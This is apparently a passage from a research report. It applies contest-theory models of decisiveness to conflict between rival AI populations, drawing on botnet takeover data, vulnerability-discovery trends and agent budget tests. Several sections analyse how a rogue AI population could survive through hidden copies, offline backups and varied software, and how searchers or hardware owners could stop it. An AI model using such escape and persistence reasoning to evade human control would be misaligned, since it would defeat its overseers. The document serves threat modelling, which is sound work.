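Dziubiński and colleagues prove that when three or more rulers form a connected network and *m* is above 1, every ruler, even the poorest, wants to attack as soon as possible, because waiting lets a larger opponent form. The fighting goes on until one ruler is left. Suppose three rulers are equal and *m* = 2. One that attacks the others in turn has a 40% chance of winning everything. If it waits for the other two to fight and then faces the winner, its chance is 20%. At *m* = 0.5 the figures are 29% and 41%, so each would rather wait. Peace can then last unless one kingdom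 is so rich that all the others want to fight for it, in which case a single ruler may still end up with everything.

Losses from war can protect a weak ruler even when *m* is above 1. Dziubiński and colleagues find that if war destroys part of the combatants' resources, a richer ruler attacks a poorer one only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If *m* = 2 and war destroys a tenth of the combined resources, the richer ruler gains on average from attacking only if it has between about 1.3 and 7.7 times the other's resources. Below that range victory is too uncertain, and above it the prize is too small to make up for the damage. For this reason, poor kingdoms can survive as buffers between large ones.

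Luck adds a risk that models with divided resources leave out. *Dynamic Winner-Take-All Conflict* (Reuveny, Maxwell and Davis, 2011) compares contests in which combatants divide the spoils with contests in which a random winner takes everything. The two versions differ only when contests repeat, in which case the winner-take-all version also produces changes in who dominates, full mobilization and surrender. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, also reports combatants going extinct.

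The effect is easiest to see at *m* = 1, where a 60–40 division never changes if the sides share the contested resources. Now suppose the winner of each round takes the whole contested fifth, and each side's chance of winning equals its current share. Each side's expected share stays the same, but runs of luck accumulate until one side has practically everything. The side that starts with 40% has a 60% chance of being the one that disappears. Below *m* = 1 the weaker side recovers more easily, but without outside supply an unlucky run can still ruin it.

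### Concentration without capture

Power can also concentrate when victory brings no lasting gain in strength. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models several groups that build up power, such as weapons or lobbying capacity, and compete in each period for resources that the winner consumes. Power wears out unless its holder keeps investing, and investing faster costs more per unit. The chances of winning follow the logistic form, with sensitivity *k*, so groups gain most from extra power when they are closely matched.

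Papazyan proves that only three kinds of outcome are stable: equality, an oligarchy in which a few groups hold equal power and the rest have none, and a dictatorship. Groups that start with similar power push each other to keep investing, so they stay level. A group that falls far behind gains too little from investing and lets its power decay. The same incentives can therefore produce equality or dictatorship, depending on the initial gap in power.

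The number of groups matters too. If all *N* groups hold the maximum amount of power, equality is stable only when

$$\frac{k(N-1)}{N^2} > \text{marginal cost of maintaining power}$$

The left side falls as *N* increases beyond 2, because each group faces more combined opposition and its own power makes less difference. With the values in one of Papazyan's simulations, *k* = 4 and a marginal cost of 0.3, equality is stable for up to 12 groups. With more groups than that, only dictatorships and sufficiently small oligarchies remain stable. Papazyan offers this as an explanation for the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 prediction that a few people end up controlling any large organization.

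Doubling the decisiveness *k* to 8 allows equality among up to 25 groups, because a group that falls slightly behind loses more, so every group has more reason to keep up. But when groups are already unequal, a higher *k* speeds up concentration. Hirshleifer's model has no counterpart to the equalizing effect, since above *m* = 1 any lead grows if both sides fight equally hard.

Papazyan's powerless groups do not strictly go extinct. With two groups, *k* = 4 and a dictator holding one unit of power, the powerless group still wins 1.8% of the time. Papazyan notes that unequal outcomes would become more likely if winners gained power and losers lost it, so adding capture feedback would leave the powerless group worse off.

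### An experiment with patronage

Akerlof, Li and Yeo (2024), in *Ruling the Roost*, tested a form of feedback in the laboratory by allowing it in some groups but not others. The subjects, 456 undergraduates in Singapore, played 30 rounds in groups of six. In every round except the last, they held an election for a "chicken", which laid two eggs per round for five rounds. Players exchanged their eggs for money at the end. Each player chose whether to run or vote, and one randomly selected voter decided the result. Candidates could promise nothing in one version of the game. In the patronage version, they could promise that round's eggs to the deciding voter, so each chicken helped its owner win the next.

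If all players care only about eggs, the theory predicts that in the patronage version the winner of the first election wins every later one. Akerlof and colleagues measured how winning affected later elections by comparing the winners and losers of tied elections, which were decided by chance. Winning a tie raised a player's chance of winning each later election by 12.8 percentage points with patronage and lowered it by 6.9 points without patronage.

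| | With patronage | Without patronage |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens won by the top player | 49.5% | 20.2% |
| Chickens won by the bottom player | 2.1% | 12.8% |
| Groups in which someone ever held at least four of the five chickens | 87% | 0% |

Men and women won about equally often in the early rounds, but with patronage the ratio of women's win rate to men's fell by about 38% over the whole game. Without patronage there was no significant gap. The players did not know one another's gender, so the gap with patronage must have come from differences in how they played. Akerlof and colleagues think these differences were small and that the feedback magnified them.

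Yet dominance was less complete than the theory predicts. Players who held at least four of the five chickens kept that position for about 10 rounds on average, not the predicted 25. They faced opponents in 88% of the elections they ran in and promised away 35% of their eggs. In 70% of the cases where they lost their position, they had made the largest offer but the deciding voter chose someone else. Among candidates who promised the same amount, voters preferred those with fewer chickens.

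The experiment did not vary decisiveness, so its results cannot identify a threshold. They do show that capture feedback can produce strong inequality from an equal start, and that third parties, in this case voters, can interrupt it if they are willing to turn down the best offer. Two AI populations fighting directly over computing power would have no voters between them, but governments and companies that decide whose systems to host could play a similar role as long as they control the hardware.

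## What sets decisiveness: noise, number of engagements and number of fronts

Most of the thresholds so far are values of *m*, so applying them requires some idea of how decisive a real conflict is. That depends on how much luck affects each engagement and on how the results of separate engagements combine. If the side that wins most of many independent engagements wins the whole conflict, the conflict can be highly decisive even when each engagement is close to a coin toss. Much of this effect disappears if the engagements share a cause of failure, or if each side just keeps the fronts it wins.

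### Luck in a single engagement

The ratio form, as noted earlier, follows if each side's performance is its effort *C* times a random factor with a suitable distribution. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe Jia's derivation, in which the factor *θ* follows the inverse exponential distribution:

$$\Pr(\theta \le z) = e^{-\alpha z^{-m}}$$

Multiplying *θ* by *C* has the same effect as multiplying *α* by *C*ᵐ. The chance that side 1 performs better is then *αC*₁ᵐ/(*αC*₁ᵐ + *αC*₂ᵐ). The *α* cancels, which leaves the ratio form with exponent *m*.

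A higher exponent *m* therefore means that luck varies less. At *m* = 1, a side whose luck is better than 75% of draws performs 4.8 times as well as the same side would with luck worse than 75% of draws. This factor falls to 2.2 at *m* = 2 and 1.5 at *m* = 4. A two-to-one lead in effort is thus smaller than this difference in luck at *m* = 1 but larger at *m* = 4.

Some engagements end without a winner. Jia extended the derivation to cases in which a side must outperform its rival by some margin:

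$$p_1 = \frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m + d\,C_2^m}, \qquad d > 1$$

At *m* = 1 and *d* = 2, a side with twice its rival's effort wins 50% of engagements, loses 20% and draws 30%. If the two sides keep fighting until one wins, the stronger side wins 71% of the time, compared with 67% if draws were impossible. Draws delay the result but make it somewhat more decisive. In this formula, they can at most double the effective *m*.

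### Many engagements

Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each engagement, which at *m* = 1 requires a lead in effort of 11 to 9. If the two sides fight 101 independent engagements and whoever wins the majority wins the conflict, the stronger side's chance of winning the conflict is 84%. The same lead would give an 84% chance in a single engagement if *m* were about 8, so the effective decisiveness of the whole conflict is about 8.

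One engagement changes the overall result only if the other engagements split evenly. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, give the formula for this probability between equal sides. With 101 engagements it is about 8%. But extra effort spread over the conflict improves a side's chances in all 101 engagements at once, so for nearly equal sides

$$m_{\text{effective}} = m \times n \times \Pr(\text{the other } n-1 \text{ engagements split evenly}) \approx 0.8\,m\sqrt{n}$$

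where *n* is the (odd) number of engagements.

| Engagements | Chance of winning a majority at 55% each | Effective decisiveness if *m* = 1 in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.9 |
| 15 | 65% | 3.1 |
| 25 | 69% | 4.0 |
| 101 | 84% | 8.0 |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 25 |

The effect is stronger when the sides are very unequal. A side with almost no chance in any one engagement must win 51 of the 101, so its odds fall roughly as the 51st power of the effort ratio. No single *m* describes such a conflict exactly, and the table gives the lowest values that apply.

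A conflict made up of very noisy fights can therefore pass the extinction threshold from the previous section. With *m* = 0.5 in each engagement, seven engagements per round give an effective decisiveness of about 1.1. This holds only if the overall winner takes the contested resources. If each engagement instead transfers its own small part of them, each side's average share equals its chance of winning a single engagement, so the decisiveness to compare with the threshold is still 0.5.

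The mathematics is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If independent judges are each right more than half the time, their majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) rejects that conclusion for real groups, mainly because real judges are not independent in the way the theorem requires.

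### Shared causes of failure

Judges who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake if they have all seen the same misleading evidence. Likewise, units that fight far apart and never communicate can all lose for the same reason if they run the same software.

A small change to Jia's derivation shows the effect of shared luck. Suppose each side's performance in an engagement is its effort, times a factor for luck in that engagement, times a second luck factor that is the same in all its engagements. Over many engagements, the first kind of luck averages out but the second does not, so the side with the higher product of effort and shared luck wins the majority. As the number of engagements grows, effective decisiveness approaches the *m* that describes the shared luck alone. If that *m* is 1, a side with an 11 to 9 lead in effort never has more than a 55% chance of winning,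 however many engagements there are.

A side with twice its rival's effort at *m* = 1 would win a majority of 101 independent engagements more than 99.9% of the time. If a single flaw decided all 101, the stronger side would win only 67% of the time. The weaker side wins a third of the engagements on average in both cases, but shared failure gives it a one-in-three chance of winning all of them, which would almost never happen if they were independent.

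Some experiments have measured how often AI systems fail together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model trade in a simulated prediction market on questions with two possible answers. They convert the correlation between the copies' errors, *ρ*, into an effective number of independent forecasters:

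$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

The correlation was 0.70, so ten copies counted as only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would count as just over 1.4. Accuracy stayed about the same as the market grew from 5 copies to 40, and no market did better than a single copy.

Using different models only partly reduced the correlation between errors. Among four model families, it was 0.68 within a family and 0.40 between families. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Begin and colleagues attributed much of the correlation to preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one open model, this stage alone raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

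All the models in that experiment were small or old by current standards. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the answers may have been in the training data. Two AI populations from rival companies could therefore share weaknesses too.

These figures cannot be converted directly into a value of *m*. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. If some questions are harder, many models will get them wrong without sharing a particular flaw. The experiments also gave every model the same question, which resembles using one method of attack against many copies at once. A long series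 of different challenges might produce more independent results.

### Simultaneous fronts and Colonel Blotto

When the two sides fight on several fronts at once, they must also decide how to divide their forces. The mathematician Émile Borel introduced the standard model, now called the Colonel Blotto game, in 1921. Each side divides a fixed force among the fronts without seeing its opponent's choice, and tries to win as many fronts as it can. The side with the larger force on a front always wins it, so decisiveness within each front is infinite.

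A side outnumbered four to one wins nothing on four fronts, because its opponent can match its entire force on every one of them. On ten fronts it wins 12.5% on average. Kovenock and Roberson summarize Roberson's 2006 solution, which gives the weaker side a share of

$$\frac{1}{2r} \qquad\text{if the number of fronts is at least } 2r$$

where *r* is the resource ratio.

Suppose one side has 40 units, the other has 10, and they fight on ten fronts. The stronger side sends an average of 4 units to each front, with every amount between 0 and 8 equally likely. The weaker side leaves any given front empty 75% of the time. When it does send forces, it chooses the amount in the same way as the stronger side and wins half the time, so it wins one front in eight on average. Kovenock and Roberson call the weaker side's approach a "guerrilla warfare" strategy.

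Additional fronts help the weaker side only up to a point. A formula in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) gives the weaker side an 8% share with five fronts and 11% with six. Its share reaches 12.5% at eight fronts and stays there.

With enough fronts, the conflict as a whole is much less decisive than each individual front. The stronger side wins fronts at odds of 2*r* − 1 to 1, or 7 to 1 in this example, which corresponds to an effective decisiveness of about 1.4. This value lies between 1 and 2 for other resource ratios. If each front had *m* = 1, both sides would spread their forces evenly and the weaker side would win 20% of the fronts, no matter how many there were.

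This protection depends on secrecy. A stronger side that could see where its rival had sent its forces could outnumber it on each of those fronts. The protection also weakens if the stronger side can reinforce all fronts at once. Kovenock and Roberson analyse a side that can buy the same level of force on every front for less than it would cost to supply each front separately. When neither side has a spending limit, that side's expected gain equals the amount it saves, and its rival's expected gain is zero. An AI population that could strengthen all its copies with one software update would have this kind of advantage.

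### When a majority of fronts decides

How the fronts count towards the final result can matter more than the chance of winning each one. Suppose the weaker side has a 5% chance on each of 100 independent fronts. If each side keeps the fronts it wins, the weaker side gets 5% of them on average. If whoever wins a majority takes everything, the weaker side almost certainly gets nothing. But if the weaker side needs to win only one front, it has a 99.4% chance of success.

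In recent work on majority contests, Kuang and Lu show how these rules affect a side's decision to fight. In their model, two sides with unequal costs of effort choose how much effort to make, with *m* at most 1 on each front. They prove that each side always spreads its effort equally across the fronts. If the weaker side's costs are twice its rival's and *m* = 1, it always competes when there is only one front. When a majority of fronts decides the contest, it competes 77% of the time with three fronts, 54% with five and 50% with seven or more.

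With seven or more fronts, the weaker side wins a quarter of the time and has no expected net gain, as in a single contest for a fixed prize with *m* of 2 or more. The results match because effective decisiveness rises above 2 between five fronts (1.9) and seven (2.2). At seven fronts, two equal sides that each committed a fixed effort would each have to spend 55% of the prize's value for an even chance of winning it. With 101 fronts, an *m* of about 0.25 on each front is enough for the same outcome.

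When the sides are very unequal, withdrawal begins at a lower *m*. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) shows that both sides are certain to compete, however unequal they are, only if *m* is at most 1/⌈*n*/2⌉, where *n* is the number of fronts and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That limit is 0.5 for three fronts and about 0.02 for 101. If the sides instead divide the prize in proportion to the fronts they win, both compete at any *m* up to 1, regardless of the number of fronts.

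Fan and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the sides split the prize equally unless one wins by a clear margin. If the stronger side has a 70% chance of winning each of seven fronts, the weaker side gets 13% of the prize on average under simple majority rule. That share rises to 19% if a side must win five fronts to take everything. A government that controlled a disputed data centre could use such a rule to make a contest between two AI populations less decisive without changing how they compete on any front.

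### When one breach decides

An attacker on a power grid, pipeline or computer network often needs to break through on only one front, so the defender has to hold them all. To keep the overall chance of a breach below 5% across 100 independent fronts, the defender must keep the chance on each front to about 1 in 2,000.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, find that with many fronts the defender's expected net gain is zero, even if it has an advantage on each front, and that it sometimes surrenders without a fight. In the version with *m* = 1, the defender is certain to compete only if it values holding all *n* fronts at least *n* − 1 times as much as the attacker values a breach. With ten fronts and valuations of 90 for the defender and 10 for the attacker, the defender wins on each front 90% of the time but holds all ten only 35% of the time, and its spending equals the expected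 value of holding them.

Higher decisiveness on each front can help the defender. Suppose the defender values holding all ten fronts at 400 and the attacker values a breach at 10. At *m* = 1, the attacker puts a little effort into every front and breaches at least one 22% of the time. If the larger force on a front always wins, small efforts are useless. Kovenock and Roberson show that the attacker then targets at most one front. In this example it attacks a quarter of the time and succeeds in half of its attacks, so the chance of a breach falls to 12.5%.

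Shared causes of failure also work differently under this rule. If the same flaw decided all 100 fronts in the earlier example, the chance of a breach would fall from 99.4% to 5%, but a successful attacker would take every front at once. A defender that runs many different systems avoids that total loss but gives the attacker many separate chances to breach at least one front.

The rule can favour a misaligned population or an aligned one. A rogue AI population is in the defender's position if it is trying to protect one secret on many machines, and in the attacker's position if it only needs one copy of itself to survive. If there were 100 hidden copies and searchers had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they would miss at least one copy 99.4% of the time. If they instead used a single method with a 95% chance of finding all the copies and a 5% chance of finding none, copies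 would survive only 5% of the time.

### From features of a conflict to thresholds

Applying the models requires first establishing how results combine and how independent they are, which gives the effective decisiveness. The remaining features determine which threshold to compare it with. For example, seven engagements per round give an effective decisiveness of 1.1, which exceeds the basic extinction threshold of 1 but not the threshold of 1.25 in the previous section's first example of equal outside supply. With that supply, the weaker side recovers from a small setback, and it would take 11 engagements per round at *m* = 0.5 for the gap to grow.

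| Feature of the conflict | Model term | Effect on the weaker side | Threshold it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| More luck in each engagement | lower *m* | helps | none, but takes the conflict further below the extinction, withdrawal and loss-of-position thresholds |
| Many independent engagements, majority wins | effective decisiveness of about 0.8*m*√*n* | hurts | the *m* per engagement needed for extinction falls from 1 to about 1.25/√*n* |
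| Shared causes of failure | effective decisiveness limited by shared luck | improves its chance of a majority | undoes the fall in the row above |
| Each side keeps the fronts it wins | outcome is a share of fronts | helps | with *m* up to 1 on each front, removes the point at which the weaker side withdraws |
| One breach decides everything | bias towards the attacker | helps it as attacker, hurts it as defender | at *m* = 1, the valuation a defender needs to be certain to compete rises to *n* − 1 times the attacker's |
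| Reusable captures | capture feedback | hurts | creates the extinction threshold at *m* = 1 |
| Refuges | minimum share for the loser | helps | prevents extinction if the minimum share exceeds the viability minimum |
| Equal outside supply | replacement rate *e*, contested fraction *c* | helps | raises the extinction threshold from 1 to 1 + *e*/*c* |
| Mutual dependence | complementarity *s* | raises its income but reduces its relative gain | lowers the *m* at which the richer side gains ground from 3 to about 2.7 at *s* = 2 |

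## Cyber conflict between AI systems

A population of AI systems that breaks into its rival's computers can gain computing power, which it can then use to keep fighting. Cyber conflict therefore resembles the repeated-capture model, in which one side shrinks towards nothing once decisiveness (*m*) exceeds 1. Criminal groups already take infected machines from one another, although the share taken has ranged from about one in seven to almost none. Researchers have also measured how quickly AI systems find software flaws and how slowly people repair them. Most of this evidence concerns the balance between attack and defence, and very little of it concerns decisiveness.

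### Machines that change hands

In April 2026, security researchers discovered PCPJack, a malicious program that spreads through cloud servers. On each new server, it removes the tools of a rival group called TeamPCP, installs itself, and steals passwords and keys, some of which open other servers. According to SentinelLABS's *PCPJack*, it also sends its operator a record of whether it has replaced the rival. An attacker can therefore remove a rival, use what it captures to spread, and track its takeovers at the same time, but SentinelLABS does not say how many servers changed hands.

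Several malicious programs can technically share a machine. Trend Micro's *Worm War* explains that operators shut rivals out to avoid sharing an infected router's bandwidth. An AI population would have a stronger reason to exclude rivals, because a large model can use all of a machine's memory and processing power.

The best figures come from Mirai, a program that infects routers, cameras and other household devices and links them into a botnet, a network under one operator's control. After its source code became public in 2016, other operators built their own variants. Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tracked 39 of them in early 2018. About 175,000 devices hosted only one variant during the study, while 28,000, or 14%, passed from one variant to another at least once. The variants did not always keep each other out, since 8.9% of infected devices hosted more than one at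 the same time.

Restarting a device removed the infection but left the device open to whichever variant found it first, usually the one just removed. Reinfection by the same variant took 1.5 hours on average, compared with 33 hours for reinfections in general.

Four years later, two descendants of Mirai hardly fought over devices. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, followed the botnets Hajime and Mozi for eight months. On any given day, fewer than 1% of infected internet addresses appeared in both botnets. The researchers counted 611 possible takeovers, equal to about 2% of the roughly 31,000 devices the two botnets held at a typical moment, and think even that is an overestimate. Hajime had ten ways of infecting devices and Mozi had fifteen, but they shared only four. The operators may have avoided each other's methods to have some devices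 to themselves.

None of these devices could run a large AI model, and people directed the botnets. The figures show that exclusion and reuse work, but we cannot use them to estimate what share of data-centre computing power two AI populations could take from each other.

### The advantage of size

Takeovers alone do not push decisiveness above 1. Suppose every machine in both populations searches for new hosts at the same rate. A population with twice as many machines finds twice as many vacant ones, but it also loses twice as many to restarts. Takeovers between the two populations cancel out, because the larger side makes twice as many attempts, but each is half as likely as the smaller side's to hit a rival machine, since the rival has half as many. The ratio between the two sides therefore stays the same, as in the capture model at *m* = 1.

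The Mirai data roughly fit this. Larger variants took over devices faster, with a correlation of −0.50 between size and time needed, but *m* = 1 would predict that too. Griffioen also found a weak negative correlation, −0.16, between a botnet's size and its growth. This is weak evidence that leads tended to shrink, as they do when *m* is below 1, because a botnet that looks unusually large on one day will tend to look smaller on the next, and all the variants were in decline.

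A new way to break into devices could matter more than a botnet's size. MASUTA, a small variant, grew from 810 devices to 3,455 in a day after its operator added one factory password that its rivals had overlooked. Such an advantage does not depend on a side's resources, so it is a bias in that side's favor and not evidence of decisiveness.

Mathematical models of competing viruses can easily be mistaken for evidence of extreme decisiveness. *Virus Propagation in Multiple Profile Networks* (2015) cites a "winner takes all" result: if a machine can host only one of two viruses, the stronger wipes out the weaker. *Networked Multi-Virus Spread with a Shared Resource* (2020) adds that a slightly higher infection rate or lower recovery rate is enough. The capture model behaves this way at *m* = 1 when one side fights a little more effectively. The better virus wins even if it starts with far fewer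 machines.

In some networks the starting position does matter. *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes* (Ye, 2021) gives conditions under which either virus can win, depending on how many machines each holds at the start, which resembles the tipping point above *m* = 1. Both viruses can also survive. *May the Best Meme Win!* (2013) studies viruses that spread through different contact networks, and finds one threshold for surviving alongside a rival and another for eliminating it. The outcome may therefore depend as much on how computers are connected, and which of them each side can reach, as on the strength of either side.

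### Copies, backups and people

A copy of a model's weights on a disconnected disk can survive even if every running machine is lost. But a backup provides no computing power, so its owner must find a host and start again with a very small share of the total. Whether the population recovers depends on *m*. Suppose it restarts with 1% of all computing power and both sides fight equally hard over everything. At *m* = 0.5, its share rises to 9% after one round, 24% after two and 36% after three. At *m* = 1.5, its share falls to 0.1% after the first round. Above the threshold, a backup prevents permanent extinction but doesn't let the population regain its share, unless it can restart beyond its rival's reach or receive machines from someone else.

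Hidden copies on running machines have the same weakness. They are hard to eliminate, as the earlier arithmetic on searching for 100 copies showed, but they have to stay small or inactive to remain hidden.

Varied software protects running machines as well as copies. If a rival can break into only half of a population's machines, the other half is a refuge however large the rival grows, and the population survives if that half is enough to meet its viability minimum. Hajime and Mozi had similar protection from each other.

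Hajime and Mozi also survived without active operators. Hajime's operators had not updated it since 2018, and police arrested Mozi's operators in 2021, yet both botnets were losing only a few devices a day in late 2022 and early 2023. Other botnets have been more fragile. In the Mirai study, each infection led to only 1.0033 new ones on average, and Griffioen concludes in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* that the variants would have died out without continual effort from their operators.

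People who control networks, hardware and electricity can intervene in ways that neither side can match. Böck and colleagues calculate that ten internet providers could cut off 82% of Mozi, even though it had no central server. An AI population concentrated in a few data centres would be at least as exposed. But as with the outside supply in the capture model, owners who repossess machines raise the extinction threshold only if they return them in a way that favours the smaller side, for example by giving each population the same number.

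### Attackers first, defenders later

Before AI systems could find many software flaws on their own, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when both sides invest more in finding such flaws, the increase favours attackers at first and defenders later. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not Michelle Garfinkel, the economist cited in earlier sections.)

In their model, a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only a zero-day, a flaw that it has found and the defender has not. If the two search independently, the expected number of zero-days is

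$$\frac{A\,(N-D)}{N}$$

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 20, the attacker has 16 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. The number falls back to 16 when each finds 80, and to zero when each finds them all. More investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws, but eventually the defender finds nearly all of them.

The defender's eventual advantage may arrive very late. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, there is a 99% chance that the attacker knows the one the defender missed, and one may be enough. The advantage also depends on defenders making the effort to find flaws, and finding them faster than programmers introduce new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) expresses doubt that slow-moving companies will invest enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves considered the short-run effect of automation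 ambiguous. Better tools might put the two sides in the range where attackers gain, but they might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which helps defenders.

Their argument is about bias, because it compares attackers with defenders at a fixed ratio of investment. Two AI populations would each do both. A simple extension of the model, which Garfinkel and Dafoe do not consider, shows what this implies for *m*. Suppose both populations run the same software and each repairs its own copy. If they find fractions *g*₁ and *g*₂ of the flaws, the ratio of flaws they can use against each other is

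$$\frac{g_1(1-g_2)}{g_2(1-g_1)}$$

If one side finds 20 of 100 flaws and the other finds 10, they have 18 and 8 usable flaws, a ratio of 2.25 to 1. If they find 90 and 45, they have 49.5 and 4.5, a ratio of 11 to 1. The stronger side finds twice as many flaws in both cases, but its advantage in usable flaws is much larger when the two sides together have found most of the 100.

If the odds of capturing a machine equal this ratio, the effective decisiveness for two nearly equal sides is 1/(1 − *g*). This assumes discoveries grow in proportion to computing power. If each search instead finds a random flaw, often one the searcher already knows, returns diminish and decisiveness rises more slowly.

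| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws per side, out of 100 | Effective *m*, proportional returns | Effective *m*, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 25 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 16 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 20 | 3.2 |

So the investment that eventually favours defence also makes the conflict between the two populations more decisive. Fewer attacks succeed, but the side with more computing power makes a larger share of those that do.

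Correlated discoveries have a similar effect. Suppose one side finds 55 of the 100 flaws, the other finds 45, and each can use only the flaws that its opponent has not found. If they search independently, they have about 30 and 20 usable flaws. If both always find the easiest flaws first, the stronger side has 10 and the weaker side has none, so both are easier to defend but only the stronger side can still attack.

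### Evidence on attack and defence

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that "offence-defence balance" can refer to the cost of an attack, the damage it does or the incentive to launch it. In 2026, AI increased the number of known flaws faster than people could repair them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help with repairs. In November, outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations suggested that hurried repairs were breaking systems.

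In April, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by making its model Claude Mythos Preview available for defensive work through Project Glasswing, whose members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million for open-source security groups.

*Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Anthropic's dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quotes, showed that the company had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities by 22 May and knew of repairs for 97, or 6%. Anthropic attributed the delay to the human work of checking, reporting and repairing flaws. In *Anthropic's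 Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low repair rate strange and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details. However, many of the disclosures were only weeks old, and developers usually get 90 days before a flaw is made public.

Repairs are slow even when attackers are already using a flaw. The credit-rating company Moody's found that such flaws take a median of 87 days to repair (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). If repairs proceeded at a constant rate, 95% of systems would still be vulnerable after a week and 79% after a month. Attackers may need much less time to exploit a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents worked out how to exploit one from a rough idea of what it was, before a public repair existed.

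In July the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. A VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. The flaws that matter most for capture are those that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, notes that the flaws AI finds are more likely to be of this kind.

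Two recent models suggest that a defender cannot always rely on spending more on defence. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a unit of defensive AI initially helps the defender more than a unit of offensive AI hurts it. But offensive AI also erodes the defences, and there is more to erode as the defender invests more, so the defender can lose its initial advantage. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares preventing break-ins with ending them sooner. When attacks are very cheap, all additional investment should go into ending break-ins sooner. When the defender invests just enough to deter an attacker, investing in both costs about a quarter less than investing in prevention alone. Ending break-ins sooner would also weaken capture feedback, because a captured machine helps its captor only while the captor holds it.

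None of this measures *m*. If attacks become easier for both populations, both lose machines faster, but the odds between them may not change. Faster attacks can still lower the extinction threshold when people redistribute machines. Suppose people repossess 1% of all machines each day and give half of them to each population. If the populations fight over another 2% a day, the earlier formula, 1 + *e*/*c*, implies that a lead grows only when *m* is above 1.5. If faster attacks raise that 2% to 20%, the threshold falls to 1.05.

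### Evidence on sensitivity to resources

Learning about *m* requires knowing how much an advantage in computing power improves a side's chances against an active opponent. The closest available evidence comes from tests that give a single AI agent a larger budget for a fixed task.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on attack and defence. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents succeeded more often with larger budgets, though some models benefited much more than others. On BOTS v1, a defensive test, larger budgets did not meaningfully improve results, and one of the cheaper runs did best. If this holds more widely, a richer population could find it easier to use its computing power to capture machines than to keep them.

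In other tests, the benefit of a larger budget soon faded. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which tests agents on vulnerability tasks from start to finish, success rose substantially when the time limit increased from 30 to 60 minutes, but rose less when it increased from 60 to 90. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that progress slowed sharply after about 150,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process). One model gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger budget, although it had reached its budget limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. These tests used models that are now well behind the best ones.

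Such results don't show that *m* is low. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finding a flaw for each $1 it spends. Its chance of success is 50% with $1, 75% with $2 and 87.5% with $3, so each extra dollar adds less. Yet if two populations of such agents race to find the same flaw, each population's chance of finding it first is almost exactly its share of their combined spending rate, which means that *m* is about 1.

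The structure of the task can raise decisiveness, *m*, considerably. If an attack requires eight successive steps, and each takes a random time that halves when computing power doubles, the race to finish first is equivalent to winning a majority of 15 engagements. The effective *m* between nearly equal sides is then about 3.1. If doubling computing power makes each step only 41% faster, the effective *m* drops to about 1.6. A budget test could therefore help if it measured both how often agents succeed and how much faster they work with more computing power.

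Leaks have the opposite effect. If an agent can find a flaw from a rumour alone, a richer population's discoveries soon become available to the poorer one. This matches Sorokin and Matros's case of empowerment, in which the leader's effort makes the follower's effort more productive.

### The threshold within reach

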